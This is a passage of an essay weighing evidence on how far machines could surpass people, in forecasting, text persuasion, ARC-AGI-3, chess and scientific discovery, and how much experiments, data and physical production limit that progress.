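*ForecastBench*, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. It uses dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms where people bet on events or compete to predict them.

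In late 2025, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated this gap with about a year of progress and projected parity for November 2026, with a wide interval. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably reached parity by July. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with a pipeline that writes sub-questions and searches for recent information. On market questions, it was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.41, so the data are not good evidence that either the system or the superforecasters are better.

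Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically from those, which it admits gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives an example of unstable early results. In March, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on a preliminary ranking. By April only one was, because more questions had been resolved. At that point the superforecasters' score on market questions was about 0.039, and the best AI's was 0.059.

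Forecasters on the market questions also see the market's current price. *The copier line* compared 527 of the test's forecasters with someone who simply copied that price. It found that 442 did worse and none demonstrably did better. If both the machines and the people are close to the market price, a tie between them is weak evidence about their own judgement.

Live contests avoid the problem of the old human baseline. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In the platform's spring tournament, people took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters gave an AI only a 15% chance of winning the summer tournament. An AI won it on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to *Artificial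 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times.

A single win is weak evidence, because each tournament has only about fifty questions and luck matters a lot. When Scott Alexander checked the summer tournament partway through, only two of the ten best people from spring were in the top ten again. Still, machines took three of the first five places.

Some developers have also made money. Hindustan Times reports that one of the people behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. An AI can help do this without having better judgement than the best people, because it can search hundreds of markets every week for mistaken prices, while a person might need hours to research one. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, also attributes the advantage to speed and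 capacity. He writes that an AI does research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. AI has caught up with the best individuals on standard questions, but nobody has yet shown that it meaningfully outperforms a trained team with good tools. Scott Alexander thinks another year or two of results should settle the question. If AI levels off at the standard of the best people, that would support the idea of a ceiling there, but if it keeps improving, the prediction will have failed.

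Older evidence suggests that ordinary people, at least, were far from the limit. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. Any ceiling near the human level would therefore have to be near the level of the best forecasters.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes some rough estimates of how far above them it might be. It uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, the best AI forecaster about 30, professionals about 35, an exceptional team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. Its three estimates of the limit assume that machines will improve on the best people by as much as:

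- prediction markets improved on simple statistical models, which gives 56
- the exceptional team improved on ordinary superforecasters, which gives 65
- chess programs improved on grandmasters, which gives 85

Suppose a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. Forecasters at these three levels would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. Scott Alexander stresses that the calculations are rough and that he used AI for some of them. He still puts the chance that machines will go far beyond people at about 70%.

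Daniel Reeves, a co-author of the study behind the lowest estimate, disagrees. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that most events people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, so he expects machines to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. The study found that prediction markets on American sports and film revenues were only slightly more accurate than polls or very simple models. But sport may be a misleading guide, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while prediction markets on sport beat it by only 0.04.

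Reeves also argues that a ceiling on forecasting would be little evidence about other tasks. Nobody can be superhuman at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, but this doesn't show that machines will stay near the human level at engineering. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things and thinks forecasting is the exception, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think the exceptions are tasks like chess, where machines far exceed people.

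The results so far cover only questions that resolve clearly and soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts still thought AI was worse than the best superforecasters at these questions. People and machines have also been poor at forecasting AI itself. Earlier in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

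### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Including a fourth experiment on charitable giving, the study covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

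To motivate the human persuaders, the researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
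|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

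The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could say. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so the AI did not win by being more truthful.

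Deutsch could welcome this result, because without its speed advantage the AI was no better than a very good person. But the result counts against Chollet's reply that people can make up the difference with tools. The debaters had weeks to prepare and could research whatever they liked, but they still could not use what they knew fast enough during the conversation. The experiment was slightly unfair to them, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer, both of which real campaigners could do.

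In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by 7 pence. This result is only a weak test of the prediction about self-interest. Giving away 21 pence costs very little, and many donors are glad to do it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor presumably meant people handing over their savings or voting for something that will harm them.

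The effects also faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A few months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Nobody knows where the limit on persuasion lies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rises roughly logarithmically with the number of claims, so each tripling adds about four points. If that continued, an AI would need more than 100 claims in a 14-minute conversation to gain the next four points, and few readers could take in so many. The ceiling on this method may therefore be the reader's attention. The study did not test other methods, which may have different limits, particularly in speech, in long relationships or over many conversations.

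### Unfamiliar games

People's clearest remaining advantage was learning to do something completely new. Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation measures this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so it measures Chollet's conversion ratio almost directly.

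People can solve every game in the set. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and sends back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from every company. It scored 99.9% with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as a game gets longer. The lower score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. The improvement with better memory support suggests that many of the failures behind that score came from losing track of earlier discoveries rather than from being unable to make them.

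The test uses human performance as its standard, which leaves almost no room to score above people, so neither score shows a machine surpassing them. The result does show how quickly machines can close a human lead. It is less clear whether Astra has matched people on Chollet's ratio, because it came to these games with vastly more earlier experience than any person has.

| Task | Margin over the best people | Known or suspected ceiling |
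|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 2.4 pawns, or nearly 800 Elo points on loosely connected scales | Perfect play, probably a draw; one rough guess is 3 to 5 pawns above grandmasters |
| Forecasting | About level with superforecasters; first, second and fifth in one tournament | Unknown; rough estimates run from 56 to 85 out of 100, where professionals score about 35 |
| Persuasion in text | 4.1 points over coached debaters; about 15 pence in the pound over canvassers | Unknown; readers' attention probably limits the present method |
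| ARC-AGI-3 | None: 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features | 100%, set by the design of the test |

Machines have a large and lasting margin only in chess, which is also the only one of these four tasks where they have been ahead for decades. In the other three, they are at the human level or modestly above it. This could be because a ceiling is nearby or because machines reached the human level only recently and are still improving, and we can't tell from the size of the margin in 2026 which explanation is right.

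### Can people learn what machines find?

If people could quickly learn whatever machines discover, a machine's lead might never last long. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this at the top level of chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network, each represented by a particular pattern of internal activity. They kept a concept only if it appeared in AlphaZero's games, human games did not explain it well, and a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples.

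Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred in such positions, then tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has knowledge about chess that people don't yet have but could learn.

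The result supports Deutsch, but only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers had also selected concepts that were easy to teach. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many of the others they could learn.

Coaching helped the debaters in the persuasion study much less. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, so they had clearly understood how the AI won, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. A debater who can't type fast enough to make 37 claims in a conversation gains little from knowing that it helps.

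Chess players have the same difficulty. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) describes how machines have surpassed professional chess players and reshaped the game. Grandmasters have trained with these programs for decades and learned a great deal from them. Over the same period, the handicap a program can give a grandmaster has grown from less than one pawn to 2.4 pawns.

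## How much could a greater intelligence learn from the observations we already have?

Some people who expect machines to far exceed us think that one of the main remaining limits will be what the machines can sense. How soon machines would reach that limit depends on how much we have missed in the observations we already have from telescopes, laboratories and archives. If we have missed most of what is there, a more intelligent machine could make many discoveries before it needed a new instrument.

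### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky argued for the second possibility in a May 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale. Stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and people read the changes as a stream of bits. After a month and a half they have about 4.2 million bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. The flickering then stops for ten years.

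Physicists work out that the grid is probably a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions. They show bright students the first 32 rows and test whether the students' models predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit the data. The second grid shows that some objects have moved, the third gives their acceleration, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. The senders, who turn out to be simulating our universe, don't realise that people have ten years to think between grids.

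Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations extremely inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite theory. The third frame matters because calculating an acceleration takes three positions, while two give only a speed.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Repetitive bits eliminate less, and bits unrelated to the question eliminate nothing. But each grid in the story has millions of bits, far more than an ideal reasoner would need to pick one theory out of a million. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to the limit.

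The story is not evidence, since its author made the message decipherable. The argument behind it rests on the theory of ideal learning, in which a learner with unlimited computation needs little data if the laws are simple, as long as the data bear on those laws.

### What the frames leave out

In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal accepts that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two of them, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. But the gains shrink quickly, and frame 2,001 of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

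The larger problem is that many theories predict the same frames of a falling apple. The apple might fall because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, because apples carry some unseen charge, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. A preference for simple theories doesn't favour Newton's explanation, that all masses attract each other, because it requires a body outside the picture about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in it.

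A video of two falling apples would make Newton's theory look worse, because the apples wouldn't visibly approach each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their gravitational pull on each other moves each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (Titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder than this pull does. The video also couldn't show how gravity weakens with distance, because as an apple falls one metre, an inverse-square force from the Earth's centre grows by three parts in ten million, and an inverse-cube force by five.

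General relativity is even harder to detect. Its early tests depended on a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and on the bending of starlight by a two-thousandth of a degree as it passes close to the Sun. Titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

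Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would think of general relativity, which is easier to defend. The spaceship theory even helps his case, because Einstein's route to general relativity began with the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. But the machine would have a very long list of candidates, and simplicity would not reliably put the true one first. A theory has to explain the whole video, including the camera and the lighting, and a false law may allow a shorter explanation of it all. The machine could use a good list to choose what to measure next, but it would still need to make the measurement.

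### Attempts to decode real messages

Readers of the forum LessWrong tried a small version of the story in 2022. They received a binary file, supposedly from aliens, that a short program had generated. The program repeatedly took two numbers, x and y, from the front of a queue, halving any that had grown too large, and added xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the back. *Alien Message Contest Solution* reports that readers had two weeks to find the rule and found it in two days.

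This is a point in Yudkowsky's favour, as the contest's organiser says. But the file used a standard number format and recorded every step of the program, whereas scientists usually see a few measurements from a much larger system. Even a simple law may be too hard to find. A follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length, and its author expected nobody to solve it. Short programs can also generate encryption-grade random numbers, which nobody knows how to trace back to their source in a practical amount of time.

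Finding a pattern also doesn't settle what it means. For an art project, Europe's Mars orbiter transmitted a simulated alien message. A year later, a father and daughter decoded it, revealing an image of five amino acids, according to ESA's *To Mars and back*. Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded ‘Alien’ Signal From Mars* says people still debate its meaning.

### The coin that nobody can out-think

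Suppose an observer has to decide whether a coin is fair or lands heads 51% of the time, and will accept a 5% chance of error in either case. After n flips, the share of heads will be close to 0.50 or 0.51, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. The best rule is to call the coin biased if the share is above the midpoint, 0.505. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so:

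1. 0.005 = 1.645 × 0.5/√n
2. √n = 1.645 × 0.5/0.005 = 164.5
3. n = 164.5² ≈ 27,000

Greater intelligence can't reduce the number of flips needed. The order of the flips carries no information about the bias, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no rule can do better than counting heads on both kinds of error. An observer who may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs only about 13,000 flips on average, which is a proven minimum too. The number of flips grows with the inverse square of the bias, so a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time would need four times as many.

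A coin flip could in principle supply a whole bit of evidence, as Yudkowsky says, but these flips supply about 0.0003 bits each. The same arithmetic applies to rare side effects of drugs and faint signals in physics. Genewein and colleagues list incomplete knowledge and the finite precision of measurements among the limits on any superintelligence. The observer could learn more from a different kind of observation, such as camera footage of how the coin leaves the hand on each flip.

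### Cause and effect

As with the people who take vitamins and live longer, no amount of passive observation can settle some questions about causes. To see exactly what is missing, imagine a sealed box with two lamps, A and B. Each is on half the time, and they match 80% of the time. Lamp A might control lamp B, B might control A, or a hidden switch might control both. All three arrangements can produce exactly the same record, but they differ once somebody forces a lamp on:

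| Arrangement | Chance B is on when someone forces A on | Chance A is on when someone forces B on |
|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 80% | 50% |
| B controls A | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden switch controls both | 50% | 50% |

Thomas gives the general proof in a footnote. A method that used only the record would receive the same input in all three cases, but it would have to give different answers. A larger neural network wouldn't help, because the data don't distinguish the cases.

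Existing data are enough when someone has already intervened, even for another purpose. During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted men by a lottery based on their dates of birth. Men whose birthdays made them more likely to be drafted were otherwise much like the rest, so the lottery was in effect an experiment. The economist Joshua Angrist later used it and existing earnings records to estimate how military service affected pay.

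Background knowledge can also settle whether A causes B. If A always changes before B, B can't be the cause. If researchers have recorded every common cause of A and B, they can compare cases in which those causes were the same to see whether B still changes with A. Other questions require only a prediction, so it doesn't matter which causes which. A more intelligent reader of the same data would probably find many natural experiments that people have overlooked.

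### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best test of how much can be learned from existing observations. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one protein's shape takes months to years of laboratory work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Biologists had worked out about 100,000 shapes but knew the amino acid sequences of billions of proteins.

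The sequences contain indirect evidence about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may be harmful unless the other changes to match. Across many related proteins, those two positions therefore tend to change together. AlphaFold uses this evidence in three steps:

1. It lines up the sequence with those of related proteins and looks for such patterns.
2. It estimates how all the pairs of amino acids relate to each other in space. It processes these pairs in triangles, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
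3. It places the amino acids in three dimensions, then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

The network was trained on structures that laboratories had deposited in a public database over decades, and from these it learned how such patterns relate to protein shapes. DeepMind also had it predict about 350,000 structures it had not been shown, kept the predictions it was most confident in, and trained a new network on both sets. This improved accuracy considerably. People had long tried to calculate shapes from the physics of folding, but the computation proved too hard for even moderately large proteins.

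The checks on AlphaFold's predictions were unusually good. In a 2020 contest, organisers asked for predictions of protein structures that laboratories had just determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Its median error was 1.46 ångströms on another 3,144 protein chains, which were deposited after its training data ended and had no close matches in those data.

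*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) describes predicted structures for more than 214 million protein sequences. If determining each structure in the laboratory took six months (an illustrative figure), the full set would take over 100 million years of work. Nobody would have attempted this, since many of the sequences are closely related. Not all the predictions are reliable, either. Even so, public databases already contained a great deal of information about protein shape that no person could extract in this way.

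AlphaFold is less accurate when few related protein sequences are available. *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust* cites about 30 related sequences as an important threshold for accuracy. The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 protein families, each with at least 30 members, from a collection of 19 billion sequences. For 732 of these families, the databases that AlphaFold normally uses contained fewer than 30 matches, so AlphaFold was not using relevant sequences that had already been collected.

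Proteins that switch between two shapes are a harder problem. AlphaFold has predicted both shapes of some of these proteins, but *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* attributes these successes to structures in AlphaFold's training data. Every protein in that study's set also appeared in the training list of OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) tested this explanation with a version of the network trained on fewer structures, and they also attribute some of the successes to the training set. So AlphaFold seems to have learned which shapes go with which sequence patterns, but not enough about folding to predict reliably how a protein changes shape.

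### Discoveries in old data

People knew before modern AI that published work contains unnoticed discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Nobody had connected the two findings. A small trial later found that fish oil helped some patients with Raynaud's.

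Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, does something similar on a larger scale. In 2025 it suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. Those results are some evidence for the suggestions, but many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients.

The system also proposed how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its main hypothesis matched what José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had found over years of experiments but not yet published. The system had not seen those results, so they were an independent check. But the team had published part of the answer in 2023, so the system had less left to work out than it first appeared.

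In astronomy, two researchers at the European Space Agency used an AI system to search about 100 million small images from the Hubble telescope's archive in two and a half days. They reported more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of them new to the scientific literature. The researchers confirmed the objects themselves by looking at the images, so the check was not independent. Most of the objects belonged to known types, such as merging galaxies, and the AI's main advantage was that it could search every image.

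Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes OpenAI's report that its system found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These flaws could give an ordinary user greater control of a computer. Programmers had been able to read this code for years. Such claims are easy to check, because running an attack shows whether a flaw is real, but the count comes from OpenAI itself.

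### How much is left in the records

Nobody has measured how much unused information existing records contain. The table gives rough judgements, based on whether the records already determine the answers people want.

| Field | What a better reader might still find | What the records lack |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | A vast amount, since axioms and code already determine the answers | Little except computing time |
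| Proteins and genomes | A great deal about shape and ancestry | Changes of shape, and families with few known relatives |
| Astronomy | Many rare objects, and some weak patterns across large surveys | Events nobody recorded, and signals too faint for the instruments |
| Biology and medicine | Many good hypotheses, and some causal answers from natural experiments | Results of treatments nobody has tried |
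| Weather | Somewhat better general rules | Precise starting conditions for the next forecast |
| Fundamental physics | Perhaps a simpler theory of what people already know | Measurements on which the rival theories disagree |

The most promising fields are those with records too large for any person to read in full and answers that are easy to check. Biology has such records, but many of its questions are about what would happen if someone intervened. For those questions, a greater intelligence could use the records to choose much better experiments, and might need far fewer of them.

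In fundamental physics, a few established theories already fit almost all the laboratory data. A superintelligence might find a better theory that fits the same data, as Einstein did when he explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than 50 years. But if two theories predict the same results for everything anyone has measured, the superintelligence would need a new measurement to choose between them.

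## Do experiments, instruments and robots set the pace?

When existing records can't settle a question, somebody has to run an experiment or build an instrument, which takes time however fast a machine thinks. If thinking took almost no time, progress might therefore depend on how long cells take to grow, factories take to build and patients take to recover.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, who also doubts that minds can be ranked on a single scale, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a machine more intelligent than people appears on 12 February 2045, and predicts that "not much" will happen the next day.

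He was replying to a scenario in which the new machine absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, then takes a few more hours to work out how artificial proteins fold. It orders proteins from online laboratories, and two days later it has a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

Kelly objects that nobody can discover how a cell ages just by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard. The work also requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years of "calendar time". A fast simulation of a cell doesn't remove the delay, because researchers have to check it against real cells, which live at their own speed.

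Kelly goes too far when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider, since Einstein and AlphaFold both got new results from existing data. His argument is much stronger against the two-day scenario, which requires a device unlike anything ever built to work almost on the first try. He expects AI to accelerate discovery and argues only that progress won't be instant.

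Kelly (2017) later listed five assumptions that he thought had no evidence behind them, including that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. In *The Thinkism Fallacy* (The Technium), he adds that solving problems also requires imagination, persistence and experience. This is less convincing, since a machine might have those too.

### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), treats the same problem as a question in economics. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in high expectations of AI, but the essay is unusually specific about what would hold it back. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. He proposes asking in the same way how much an extra unit of intelligence helps with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He lists five things:

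- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery take a certain time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so better reasoning extends predictions only slightly.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments limit what anyone can do, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of those limits.
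- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Genewein and colleagues include two similar items in their list of limits on any superintelligence. The first, "real time", is that experiments can go no faster than the processes they study unless someone can simulate the system precisely enough, which is hard for organisms, economies and societies. The second, "physical manipulation", is that moving and assembling matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to build with finite resources. They add that if machines must form new concepts from raw observation, those concepts must also be tested against the world. Intelligence might then grow only as fast as experimental science.

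Amodei thinks most of these limits will loosen over time, because an intelligent system can work on loosening them. It might design a cell test to replace an animal test, or help build a bigger accelerator. He predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

Amodei's reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that cleverer researchers could have made such discoveries much sooner. The inference is reasonable for CRISPR, though people tend to remember the discoveries that look obvious in hindsight.

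### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose a project spends a share f of its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else s times faster. Then:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
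|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If experiments take 30% of the time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only 3.3 times faster. If they take 5%, the limit is 20 times faster. The table also shows that when experiments take 80% of the time, thinking ten times faster speeds up the project almost as much as thinking infinitely fast.

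Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biology. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the experiments that nobody can shorten or avoid take up at most 10% of the time biological research takes today.

He is also open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one. These views can be consistent, even though both imply progress at least 100 times faster than now. Suppose the longest chain of experiments that depend on one another would take five years even with instant thought. Nobody could fit that chain into one year, but with enough laboratories, researchers could run hundreds of such chains side by side and finish them all in five. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of work, whereas extra intelligence might make it easier to add experiments to the list than to reduce the time the longest chain takes.

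Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, writes in a Bloomberg column reprinted in News India Times that other researchers at Anthropic have cited Amdahl's law. They expect that even with self-improving AI, speeding up one part of a process will usually move the bottleneck elsewhere.

### A vaccine in 342 days

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a useful test because the company designed it very quickly and the dates are public. Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

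| Stage | Finished | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch for trials | 7 February | 25 | 7% |
| Checking the batch and preparing the first trial | 16 March | 38 | 11% |
| Early human trials, up to the start of the main trial | 27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Main trial, up to the first results | 16 November | 112 | 33% |
| Further analysis and official review | 18 December | 32 | 9% |

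If Moderna had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days and finished 0.6% sooner. If the final analysis and review had also taken no time, it would have finished about 11% sooner. The design took only two days because scientists had spent years studying related viruses, and a greater intelligence might have shortened that earlier work. But once the genome was available, nearly all the time went on making the vaccine and testing it in people.

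Ordinary drugs take much longer, typically 10 to 15 years according to Buntz (2025) in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*. He also reports that, according to Anthropic, the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time needed to document a clinical study from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. That is about 10,000 times faster, but ten weeks is less than 2% of ten years, so one such saving would bring a drug to patients less than 2% sooner. The real saving could be larger, because a drug needs several of these documents, or smaller, because some can be written while other work continues.

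Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib shows the same pattern when AI does more of the thinking. The company used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and design a molecule that acts on it. This work took about 18 months, ending in early 2021. Results from a mid-stage trial of 71 patients appeared more than four years later, in June 2025, and the drug still needed larger trials.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. To compare the average result in two equal groups, researchers usually need about 15.7/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. That is about 390 patients per group for a weak effect of 0.2 and 25 for a strong effect of 0.8. A better designer could therefore make trials much smaller by producing more effective drugs. The time each patient takes to respond is harder to reduce. To find out whether a drug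 prevents dementia over ten years, researchers have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign they trust.

He also thinks regulators should arguably have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months. Moderna's main trial alone took 112 days to produce results, so approval in two months would have required regulators to accept less evidence or let researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Both are decisions about acceptable risk, which a more intelligent vaccine designer could not have made for the public.

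### What the Manhattan Project spent its money on

Mukunda's historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The United States gathered some of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos, but their laboratory took only a small part of the budget. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives the spending up to the end of 1945, and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same dollar amounts.

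| Site or purpose | Millions of 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead and heavy water | 64 | 3% |

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, concludes that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money was spent on the plants that made the material for the bombs. He thinks Germany never came close to a bomb mainly because it never built such an industry, even though its scientists were not far behind. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the project had needed its scientists, but that scientists alone could not have produced the bomb.

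The comparison is limited because it measures spending rather than time, and because the production plants also needed a great deal of thought. Some of the spending was also due to a lack of knowledge. Oak Ridge's two largest plants used different methods to enrich uranium, partly because nobody knew in advance which would work well enough. After the war, the government shut down most of the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, and relied on the other method. Y-12 had cost $478 million, more than six times as much as Los Alamos. The two plants worked together during the war, so better knowledge could not have saved the whole sum, but it might have saved much of it.

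So intelligence could have reduced the cost of the factories as well as the physics. But even a perfect planner would have needed people to build at least one enormous plant.

### Can intelligence speed up the experiments?

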